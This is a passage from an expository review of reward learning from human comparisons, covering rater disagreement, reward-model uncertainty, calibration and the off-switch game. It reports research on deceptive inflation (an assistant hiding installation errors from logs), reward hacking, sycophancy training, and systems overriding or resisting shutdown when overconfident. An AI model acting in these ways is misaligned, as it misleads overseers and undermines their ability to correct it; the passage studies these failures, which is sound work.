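The proof depends on a population whose average values no method can recover from comparisons. For example, suppose β is 5 and about 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special answer wins about half of its comparisons, because the minority almost always pick it and the majority reject it only slightly more often than not. The other answers tie with each other, so every pair splits about evenly. With 10,000 comparisons of each pair, the learner would report a difference of zero, give or take 0.04, even though the special answer is worth about 0.2 on average and the others 0.08.

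Gölz and colleagues show that when β is large, the distortion of standard training is at least about β, roughly twice this minimum. An alternative called Nash learning chooses a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, and it achieves the minimum.

Designers usually limit how far training may move a language model from its original behaviour. With this limit, the difference can be much greater, and the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. A single set of scores can't match every win rate in a divided population, so the fitted scores are less accurate for pairs that raters seldom compared. If the limit leaves the model a real choice only between the two answers in such a pair, the model may favour the wrong one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also notes that how much training promotes an answer depends on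 both the original model and the answer's Borda score.

These are all worst cases, and information about users can improve on them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) assumes the learner knows which groups each user belongs to, perhaps from account settings, and can treat groups differently. The method needs only one comparison per user. As data accumulate, it matches the best possible bound within every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the loss for that group approaches zero. But the method needs enough users from each group, and it can't improve on the original bound if the groups are unrelated to preferences.

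Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured welfare with ratings they had held back. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning applied to everyone together. Both figures are far below the theoretical extremes. But because the choices were simulated, the test can't show whether real people's mistakes reveal how much they care, as the theory requires.

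### Asking the same person more than once

A 60% win rate could come from raters who disagree or from identical raters who each pick A 60% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a class of estimators covering most practical methods cannot use anonymous comparisons to measure how much preferences vary between people. Pairs of comparisons by the same person are enough. If each rater judged A and B twice, the raters in the 60/40 example would always repeat their first answer, while identical raters who chose independently each time would do so only 52% of the time. The test fails if people remember their first answer and stick to it. Even when it works, it shows that the raters disagree but not that B's supporters care ten times as much.

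The same 60% could come from a population in which 20% prefer A and 80% have no preference but pick at random because they have to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that improving the estimator cannot separate such cases, because the anonymous choices are the same. It considers adding repeated questions to the same rater and an option to abstain. In this population, up to 80% of raters would abstain, although some might do so because they found A and B impossible to compare rather than equal.

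The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify the different types of rater, so recovering the full mix of preferences requires rankings of at least three answers. In the example with three answers, rankings would show the two types directly, because 60% of raters would rank the answers A, B, C and 40% would rank them B, C, A.

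### Models of individual raters

If each user's preferred answer were known, a chatbot could give A to one group and B to the other, and nobody would have to weigh 1 point against 10. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method called low-rank reward modelling, which learns a few basic scoring functions and a separate set of weights on them for each rater. One function might give higher scores to short answers and another to friendly ones. Once the functions are fixed, a few comparisons are enough to fit a new rater's weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether a single model can infer a new person's rewards from a few of their comparisons. Both approaches need several comparisons identified as coming from the same person. Estimates based on so few choices are bound to be uncertain, and a single score per answer would not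 show that uncertainty.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, attach intervals to the rewards, but they assume that all raters share one reward function and differ only in how reliably they follow it. In the Bradley-Terry formula, they replace β with a reliability s(x), which the learner estimates from the rater's traits x, such as age, education and familiarity with language models, so these traits must be recorded for every comparison. The method estimates rewards and reliability together and widens the reward intervals to allow for uncertainty about reliability. In simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true reward between 92% and 95% of the time. As in the grid-world tests, the simulated raters followed the assumed model, so these results check the calculation but not whether the intervals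 remain accurate when the model is wrong.

Liu and colleagues then applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 raters from 75 countries. They found, for instance, that raters aged 55 to 64 were more reliable than the baseline group by 0.283 on the scale of s(x), with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289. This interval is probably too narrow, because the method treats all the comparisons as independent, although each rater supplied an average of about 28. The PRISM raters had also scored the answers numerically, but Liu and colleagues kept only which score was higher, which discarded any information in the scores about how much the raters cared.

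The bigger problem is that everyone shares one reward function, so the model can account for a group that consistently disagrees with the others only by giving its members a negative s(x), which Liu and colleagues interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. In the 60/40 example, one of the two groups would have to be adversarial, and the choices alone can't show which, because reversing the sign of every reward and every s(x) leaves all the predictions unchanged, just as the reversed driver took the same roads as the driver in a hurry. Liu and colleagues rule out this reversal by fixing the weight of one recorded trait in advance. Similarly, raters aged 55 to 64 may be more careful judges, or their tastes may be closer to the learned reward function.

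The intervals can still prevent some false confidence. Liu and colleagues compared film reviews by two language models, which scored 0.494 and 0.472. A standard reward model would have ranked the first higher, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so they called it a tie. They also chose among candidate answers by the lower end of each interval instead of the estimated reward. This gave better answers in 17 of 20 settings, as scored by another reward model rather than by people.

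### Raters who see only part of what happened

Knowing everything about the raters doesn't help if they are misinformed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from video. They sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

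Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe such a rater mathematically. The rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of events s that produced it. The value they give to the observation is an average over these possibilities:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where G(s) is what the sequence is really worth to them. They then choose between observations by the Bradley-Terry formula, with V in place of the true values. Standard training assumes they saw everything, so it treats V as the value of what the AI did.

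In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the rater sees. Suppose a failed installation is worth −8 to the rater if the log reports the error and −10 if the assistant hides it, because a hidden failure is harder to fix. Making no attempt is worth 0. When the log shows nothing about the installation, a trusting rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant made no attempt, so they value that log at −1. With a β of 1, they prefer it to a log with an error 99.9% of the time. The learner estimates that hiding a failure is worth 7 points more than reporting it, when it is worth 2 points less. More comparisons by raters with the same beliefs would only make the learner more certain of this estimate.

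Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The system earns a higher apparent score while increasing how much the rater overestimates it on average. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and a suspicious rater assumes that the assistant did nothing. Standard training then teaches the assistant to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if events fully determine what the rater sees, a system that is optimal by the learned scores but not by the true values must show at least one of these failures. Both failures are measured against a system that is optimal by the true values but not by the learned scores.

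A learner that knows the rater's beliefs can correct for them, but only in some cases. Adding an amount G′(s) to the value of each sequence of states s doesn't change the rater's choices if these amounts average to zero under the rater's beliefs after every observation. The learner can rule out any G′ that isn't a sum of values for the individual states in s. If only G′ = 0 remains, the comparisons determine the true values, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any decision.

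In the first example, more than one set of values could explain the rater's choices. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that it was, and values the log at 10, then success may be worth 10 either way. But the rater would make the same choices if success were worth 100 with errors suppressed and 0 without. A learner that settled on the second explanation would train the assistant to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the rater. In the second example, the rater is still unsure what a silent log means, but only one assignment of values to the individual states would produce the rater's choices.

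Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on four simulated cases, two from each example. The standard learner chose the wrong action in all four, while the learner given the rater's beliefs chose the best action in three. This second learner failed in one of the two cases from the first example, and they attribute its success in the other to luck because the ambiguity remained.

They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's results on discount factors, but the possible error grows as the beliefs get closer to leaving an ambiguity. Finding out what raters believe is a harder problem. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* represents a belief as a list of how strongly the rater thinks various features are present,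 but acknowledges that nobody has a list of the features people use.

As an alternative to modelling beliefs, Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap judgments from partial views with a few expensive ones from raters who see everything. In the first example, a rater who could read the assistant's commands would know when it was suppressing errors. That rater's choices could distinguish between the two explanations, which no number of logs would do.

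## How reward models estimate their own uncertainty

Raters who can see everything an AI did are expensive, so designers want to know which answers most need review. A single score is little help, because 2.0 looks the same whether the reward model was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or none. Researchers have therefore built reward models that report a range around each score. The range usually shows how much the score might have differed if training had gone differently. This helps identify answers for which the training data provide little evidence, but it doesn't reveal errors in the data.

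### Disagreement and ignorance

If a reward model gives response A a 60% chance of beating response B, raters may split 60/40, or the model may have had too little data to make a better forecast. Statisticians call randomness in the data aleatoric uncertainty and a lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Collecting more comparisons reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

An ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task, can separate the two:

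variance of the choice = variance of the models' forecasts + average of p × (1 − p)

If five models all forecast a 60% chance that A wins, the total variance is 0.24 and all of it comes from the raters. If they forecast 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the average and the total variance are the same, but 0.08 of the variance comes from disagreement between the models.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, assumes that each answer has one fixed reward and that all the randomness lies in the raters' choices. A range around the reward then measures only a lack of knowledge, whereas the spread that Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate measures hidden context. A designer who confuses the two may pay for thousands of extra comparisons when the spread comes from disagreement among raters.

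### Four ways to compute a range

The basic ensemble consists of K reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Each model scores the answer, and the designer takes the mean m and the standard deviation s:

m = (1 / K) × Σ rᵢ

s = √( Σ (rᵢ − m)² / (K − 1) )

The range then runs from m − k × s to m + k × s, where the designer chooses k. Some researchers also vary the data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) randomly left out each comparison or counted it twice, with equal probability, and repeated this for each model.

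The scores from an ensemble of reward models can vary widely even when its members make the same forecasts about which answer people will prefer. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a model that scores a pair of answers 3 and 1 makes the same forecast as one that scores them 13 and 11. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Both models would then give scores close to 1 and −1. According to *RewardUQ*, practitioners often overlook this step.

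Training many complete language models is expensive, so *RewardUQ* compares four cheaper methods.

| Method | How it works | What the spread reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks on a shared base | One language model turns each answer into a fixed list of numbers, and 20 small networks each learn to score that list | How much the score depends on each network's random starting point |
| Adapter ensemble | Eight sets of small adjustments to one language model, each trained on the same comparisons | How much different adjustments disagree after fitting the same data |
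| Dropout | One trained model scores the answer 20 times, each time with some inputs to its last layer randomly switched off | How much the score depends on particular inputs |
| Bayesian last layer | A posterior over the weights of a single final layer | How little the comparisons say about answers with these features |

All four methods are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, but each captures only uncertainty about the part of the model it varies. For example, differences between the small networks' outputs cannot reflect uncertainty about anything the shared list of numbers leaves out.

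The Bayesian method shows most clearly where a range comes from. The language model turns an answer into a list of numbers z, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The method starts with a bell-curve prior over the weights, finds the weights with the highest posterior probability and approximates the posterior by another bell curve around them. The spread for an answer is

s = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

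The sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ describe the preferred and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of the prior. The exact formula also gives each comparison a weight, which *RewardUQ* leaves out to save computation.

Suppose z has two entries, length and accuracy, and λ is 1. In 1,000 comparisons, the answers differ only by one unit of length, and in another 10 they differ only by one unit of accuracy. An answer with 3 units of length and none of accuracy has a spread of 3/√1001, or about 0.09, while one with 3 units of accuracy and none of length has a spread of 3/√11, or about 0.90. The second spread should be larger, because raters have compared few answers that differ in accuracy.

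Swapping z⁺ and z⁻ doesn't change H. If every rater had made the opposite choice, the scores would change sign but their spreads would stay the same. The spread depends on which answers the raters compared, so it can't show whether their choices were good evidence of what they want.

### Scoring the forecasts and the ranges

Researchers usually summarize predictive calibration by the expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into bins of similar probability, compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the predicted event occurred, and average the gaps:

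ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |observed frequency in bin m − average forecast in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of forecasts in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model makes 600 forecasts of 70%, of which 65% turn out right, and 400 forecasts of 90%, of which 80% turn out right. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07.

To test the ranges, *RewardUQ* converts them into limits on the probability that A beats B. The upper limit combines the top of A's range with the bottom of B's, and the lower limit does the reverse. A second error measure counts only how far observed frequencies fall outside these limits. A model could get a perfect result by making every range enormous, so the researchers also count how often the ranges of the two answers don't overlap at all. They call these forecasts confident, and combine them into a ranking score:

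ranking score = CT / (W + 0.2 × (1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2 × W)

W is the share of comparisons the model gets right, CT is the share it gets right confidently, and CF is the share it gets wrong confidently. A model that is right on 70% of comparisons, confidently right on 35% and confidently wrong on 5% has a ranking score of about 0.35. The 0.2 sets the balance between accuracy and well-placed confidence, which the researchers acknowledge involves trade-offs.

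### What the comparison found

The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons and 1,000 for validation. They chose the settings with the best ranking score among those that kept the expected calibration error within 0.05 and the error of the ranges within 0.01. They ran the final test on RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. To see whether the results depended on the training data, they repeated the training on datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons.

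The experiments also varied the underlying language model. Some versions started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million comparisons. Because of the cost, the adapter and dropout methods were tested only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model fixed did much better with a Skywork model. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapter and dropout methods, which adjust the language model. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

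For the two models examined most closely for calibration, the expected calibration error was below 0.1 for every method and the error of the ranges was below 0.01. Across all settings, the error of the ranges typically stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the small networks on the largest general-purpose model. These results are respectable, though an expected calibration error of 0.1 means that forecasts in a typical bin are off by 10 percentage points.

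The labels in UltraFeedback come from an AI system, so a model trained on them learns to predict that system's judgments. The researchers recommend starting every member of an ensemble from the same strong reward model, which improves accuracy but may also pass that model's mistakes on to every member. They chose not to test what happens when a language model trains against these rewards, because the details of that training could obscure the quality of the estimates, so it remains unclear whether shared mistakes would be a problem there.

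### Subtracting the spread from the score

The main use of the range is to stop a language model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Instead of the mean score, training uses a penalized score:

penalized score = m − k × s

Suppose one of five reward models happens to give a high score to an off-topic answer, and the five scores are 3.0, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 1.25, so subtracting two standard deviations reduces the score to −1.7. An answer with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.5 after the same penalty, so it ranks above the off-topic answer, whereas ranking by the mean alone would have put the off-topic answer first.

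Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three rules: the mean, the lowest score in the ensemble, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* shows that all three are versions of one formula. It starts from standard training, which maximizes the reward minus a weight τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original language model. It then imagines an adversary who can replace the reward model's probabilities for an answer's reward with more pessimistic ones, at a cost of τ times the divergence between the two. The worst the adversary can do is reduce the score to

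−τ × log( average of exp(−r / τ) )

where the average runs over the possible rewards r. When τ is very large, changing the probabilities costs too much and the result is the mean. When τ is close to zero, the result is the lowest score in the ensemble. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the result is exactly m − s² / (2τ), which is the variance rule with its multiple already set.

Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −1, for a mean of 1.4. The full formula gives 1.32 when τ is 10, 0.43 when τ is 1, and −0.84, close to the lowest score, when τ is 0.1. For the same three values of τ, the bell-curve version gives 1.32, 0.60, and −6.6, which is far below any score in the ensemble. The bell-curve version is therefore safe only when τ is large or the scores follow a bell curve.

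The formula penalizes the variance, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation. If the spread doubles, the standard deviation penalty doubles but the variance penalty quadruples. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five models, the estimate's typical error is about 71% of the true variance.

The penalty for uncertainty comes from the decision to guard against exploitation, and the theory doesn't require it. Another derivation in the same paper averages over the possible rewards without an adversary, which flips the sign of the penalty. A bell curve then gives m + s² / (2τ), so uncertainty raises the score. The paper contains no experiments, and its scheme depends on the spread tracking the model's real lack of knowledge. The paper suggests recording how sure raters are, because standard training gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference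 the same label.

### Earlier experiments with ensembles

Gleave and Irving tested ensembles of reward models in 2022 on human comparisons of text summaries. The ensemble's predictions were well calibrated overall, but the disagreement among its members was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. The researchers trained a separate model on all the human data and used it to generate new labels, so that they knew the true probability of every choice. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36. They also used the ensemble to select 4,096 comparisons for training, including by picking those on which its members disagreed most, but this worked no better than selecting at random. They suspected that the members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained language model.

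Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. They trained small reward models on synthetic labels and used a separate "gold" reward model to represent the true reward. When the system picked the highest-scoring of many answers, the lowest-score and variance rules completely prevented overoptimization, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true reward falls. The plain mean didn't prevent it when 25% of the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Random label noise is a relatively favourable test because it doesn't push all the reward models towards the same mistake.

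Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suspicion about pretraining directly, using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose differently more than half the time.

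Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining rather than only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat single models, but neither eliminated the problem. In one case, every member gave a positive score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Training for factual accuracy produced summaries that were too short, and training for summary quality produced ones that were too long.

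Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three scoring layers on one shared network performed about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapters protected against exploitation better than separate scoring layers did. Later work therefore still supports both the general benefit of ensembles and the concern about shared pretraining. All four methods in *RewardUQ* nevertheless rely on a single pretrained model at a time, which saves compute but loses the variety between separately pretrained models that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

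### Five models that share a mistake

Suppose a designer trains five reward models on comparisons by raters who favour long answers. A long, padded answer is worth 0.5 to the people who will use it, but the models score it 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.07. Subtracting a penalty of two standard deviations leaves 1.86, almost four times the true value.

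The penalty can even widen the padded answer's lead. Suppose a concise answer is worth 1.5, and the models, which were trained on few answers like it, score it 1.2, 1.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.3. The mean is 1.3 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the penalized score is 0.85. The padded answer led by 0.7 before the penalty and now leads by 1.0. A larger k doesn't help, because lowering the padded answer's score to its true value would take a penalty of about 21 standard deviations, which would lower the concise answer's score to −3.4.

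Each model's score can be written as

rᵢ = true value + b + eᵢ

where b is the error that all the models share, here 1.5, and eᵢ is the error peculiar to one model. The standard deviation measures how much the scores differ from each other, so b cancels out of it. Adding more models averages away the individual errors and leaves b untouched. Taking the lowest score doesn't help much either, since it is 1.9. Even the adversary in the unifying formula can only shift probability between scores that some member gave, so it can't push the result below 1.9.

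The ensemble would look well calibrated on held-out comparisons by the same kind of raters. With a Boltzmann β of 1, the mean scores of 2.0 and 1.3 predict that raters choose the padded answer 67% of the time. If the new raters favour length as much as the original ones, they will choose it at that rate and the calibration error will be zero, even though choices based on the true values would have favoured the padded answer only 27% of the time.

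### Assuming that uncertainty limits the error

Most papers on penalized scores take it for granted that a reward model's errors are small where its uncertainty is small. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states this as a formal assumption:

average of |learned reward − true reward| ≤ f(σₘ, σₕ)

Here σₘ is the disagreement within an ensemble, σₕ is the disagreement among human annotators, and f is a function that increases with both. In this method, the ensemble estimates the value of each action, and the system divides the mean estimate by 1 plus a weighted sum of the two disagreements. With the weights used in the experiments, the adjusted value is

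m / (1 + σₘ + σₕ)

The assumption is plausible when errors come from too little data, because separately trained models tend to guess differently about unfamiliar cases. It is also plausible when annotators make independent mistakes, or when some notice a problem that others miss.

The inequality fails when the models and raters all make the same mistake. The five models and their raters agree about the padded answer, so σₘ is 0.07 and σₕ is close to zero, and the method reduces the score only from 2.0 to about 1.87. A larger f could make the inequality hold, but it would have to allow for an error of 1.5 at a disagreement of 0.07. Since f is increasing, it would then have to allow at least as much at every higher level of disagreement, including for the concise answer, where the error is only 0.2. Disagreement would then no longer help to tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones.

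Singha's main experiments place an agent in a grid with a goal worth 10 and traps that appear to be worth 4 but are harmful. Three simulated annotators stand in for people who disagree about the traps. One gives steady estimates close to the true value, another finds the traps moderately attractive, and a third gives them highly erratic rewards. On the largest grid, the method reduced trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard learner, from about 4,290 to 274. In a further test, a standard learner made about 16 trap visits. Discounting only for the ensemble's disagreement reduced this to 4, discounting only for the annotators' disagreement reduced it to 9, and discounting for both reduced it to about zero.

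These results show that the method works when annotators disagree about the traps, but Singha programmed them to disagree there. If all three had found the traps equally attractive, σₕ would have been zero. Singha acknowledges that the method would preserve a bias that appears consistently in the feedback. The paper also reports a gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, but the returns in its table, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart. With those figures, the gap still fell by 83% from the baseline's 77.6, rather than the 95.9% that Singha reports.

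Dividing by the uncertainty also makes actions with negative mean values look better. For example, if an action has a mean value of −2, total disagreement of 1 raises its adjusted value to −1. Singha's proof that more uncertainty lowers the value covers only positive means. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty lowers the value whether the mean is positive or negative.

### Does training for approval damage calibration?

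A system trained to please people could also lose its calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. In training, a user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question and asked whether the model agreed. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting the user and gained 0.2 for anything else, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident wording. Sahoo then used 1,000 multiple-choice questions to compare this version with the original and with one trained on correct answers.

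| Version | Expected calibration error | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

Calibration didn't collapse, despite the paper's title. If the training had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the first and last rows would appear about 38% of the time (p = 0.38). Sahoo acknowledges this and estimates that detecting such a small effect would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The training may also have been too weak to overcome the model's tendency to correct the user, which it had done in two of three sampled exchanges before training.

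Sahoo then used 200 of the questions to recalibrate each version and tested it on the other 800. The error fell to 0.060 for the original, 0.037 for the version trained on correct answers and 0.042 for the sycophantic one. Sahoo emphasizes that the sycophantic version still had a higher error than the one trained on correct answers, but its error was lower than the original's, so the gap is weak evidence of lasting damage.

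The experiment measured a language model's confidence in factual answers, not a reward model's confidence about preferences. It also tested the model on ordinary questions, whereas the training rewarded agreement with a user's mistake. A model could remain calibrated on those questions but become badly overconfident whenever a user suggests a wrong answer.

Calibration may matter more in the reward model itself. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models that estimate the probability that an AI's attempt to fix a software problem succeeded. It compared two models that were almost equally useful for picking the best of several attempts, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but one had a third of the other's calibration error. A system trained against the better-calibrated model improved steadily, while training against the other became unstable and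 eventually collapsed. The better-calibrated model was also better overall at distinguishing successes from failures, so the experiment doesn't show how much calibration contributed on its own.

In another test, Shum and colleagues changed the mix of successful and failed attempts in the training data. With two successes for every failure, the calibration error was 0.080, and picking the best of 32 attempts solved 62.0% of problems. With one success for every eight failures, the calibration error rose to 0.349, but the system still solved 60.2%. A designer who looked only at how well the reward model picked solutions would hardly have noticed that its calibration was worse. Shum and colleagues could measure these errors because they could run tests on the code. Such tests are imperfect, but they check what the score is supposed to predict, and there is no equivalent test of whether an answer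 is worth 0.5 or 2.0 to someone.

### What held-out comparisons can establish

Designers can use held-out comparisons to measure how well a reward model predicts similar raters' choices between similar answers. With an ensemble, they can also check whether the predictions are less accurate when its members disagree. If they are much less accurate, designers have good reason to send those cases to more raters.

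Even for predictions, a low calibration error means only that the average forecast in each bin is close to the share of those forecasts that are right. Suppose half of a model's 70% forecasts concern safety questions, where they are right 90% of the time, and half concern medical questions, where they are right 50% of the time. The bin as a whole is perfectly calibrated, but the medical forecasts are no better than a coin toss. Researchers can find such errors by checking each type of question separately, if they think of the right types and have enough comparisons for each.

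The results also apply only to answers like those tested. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, training a language model against one reward model made the reward models disagree more about its new answers. A designer therefore needs new comparisons of answers the language model gives after training. These can reveal answers that the reward model scores highly but raters do not, such as fluent but off-topic replies.

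Even these new comparisons can't show how often a range contains an answer's true value to people. If the raters favour longer answers, the reward model's predictions of their choices could remain perfectly calibrated while training makes the answers steadily worse.

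## What miscalibration does to a system meant to defer

If training is making a system's answers worse, the people running it may notice and try to stop it. A system that pursues a goal can usually achieve more by staying on, so it may have a reason to resist. In 2015, the AI researcher Nate Soares and colleagues set out four conditions for a system that wouldn't resist, which they called corrigible. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the conditions: the system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

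Russell and others hoped that uncertainty about preferences would produce some deference without special programming. A system that may be wrong about what people want can gain from letting them stop it. But whether it lets them depends on how uncertain it actually is, even if the evidence warrants more or less uncertainty.

### Why uncertainty is a reason to ask

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell formalized this idea in 2017 as the off-switch game. A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a person. Its objective is to maximize the person's utility, but only the person knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

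*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example of Russell's. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that she likes the plan, in which case it is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, so the assistant asks.

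When acting looks better than doing nothing, the advantage of asking over acting is

P(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0

In the hotel example, the advantage of asking is 0.4 × 20, or 8, which is the harm the assistant expects to do by booking without asking. If the assistant instead thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, it expects a value of 40 from booking and 40.5 from asking, so the advantage shrinks to 0.5. The advantage never becomes negative as long as asking is free and the user approves exactly those plans that are good for her.

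Her refusal matters because it is evidence that the plan is bad. If a power cut instead stopped half of all bookings at random, waiting to see whether the power failed would be worth only 5, half the value of booking at once.

### A narrow belief in the wrong place

Suppose the user stayed in expensive hotels when her employer paid, but now pays for herself, so the booking would be worth −20 to her. The assistant's model of her doesn't account for who pays, so it concludes from her past stays that the booking is worth between 10 and 60. It calculates an expected value of 35 for booking the room, and the same for asking first, because it sees no chance that she will refuse. If asking has any downside, such as taking a few seconds of her time, the assistant books the room without asking and she loses 20.

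A wider belief would have protected her even with the same wrong average. If the assistant had thought the booking was worth between −40 and 110, it would have expected a value of 35 from acting and 40.3 from asking. It would have asked unless asking had a downside greater than 5.3, and she would have refused. The advantage of asking falls to 1.1 with a range from −15 to 85 and disappears with a range from 0 to 70. A learner whose intervals narrow around a wrong value, as in the habit example, can therefore become less likely to ask the longer it serves someone.

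Designers can't solve this by making every belief as wide as possible. In simulations of the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors found that the robot was most useful when its belief had the same variance as the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games) describes a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would probably never do anything unwelcome, but nobody would want it because it would demand so much attention.

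### How reliable the person has to be

So far, the user has always answered correctly. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear her, or that she might lie, deceive herself or answer strategically. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, whichever answer is right, asking still beats acting as long as

ε < L / (G + L)

where L is the expected harm of going ahead unasked, and G is the expected gain from going ahead only when the plan is good. For the range from −40 to 60, G is 18 and L is 8, so the assistant asks even if her answers are wrong up to 31% of the time. For the range from −10 to 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, and the limit falls to Neth's figure of about 1.2%.

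*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes the same decision as a choice between trusting the system's own belief and trusting the person to act rationally. If a good outcome and a bad one matter equally, the formula reduces to asking only if the person is more likely to be right than the system is. The learner in the ten-trial example, with odds of 4,096 to 1, would stop asking if the person were wrong more than once in 4,097 answers. With the correct odds of 161 to 1, it would stop only if the person were wrong more than once in 162.

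Ignoring a probable slip of the tongue can be sensible, and if the system's confidence is well founded, overriding the person is in their interest. Neth accepts that an assistant that does this acts rationally by its own standards. But the off-switch game appealed to designers because they wouldn't have to write down the correct reward function. If people can give misleading answers, whether the system defers depends on its prior, and Neth thinks a correct prior is presumably as hard to write down as a correct reward function.

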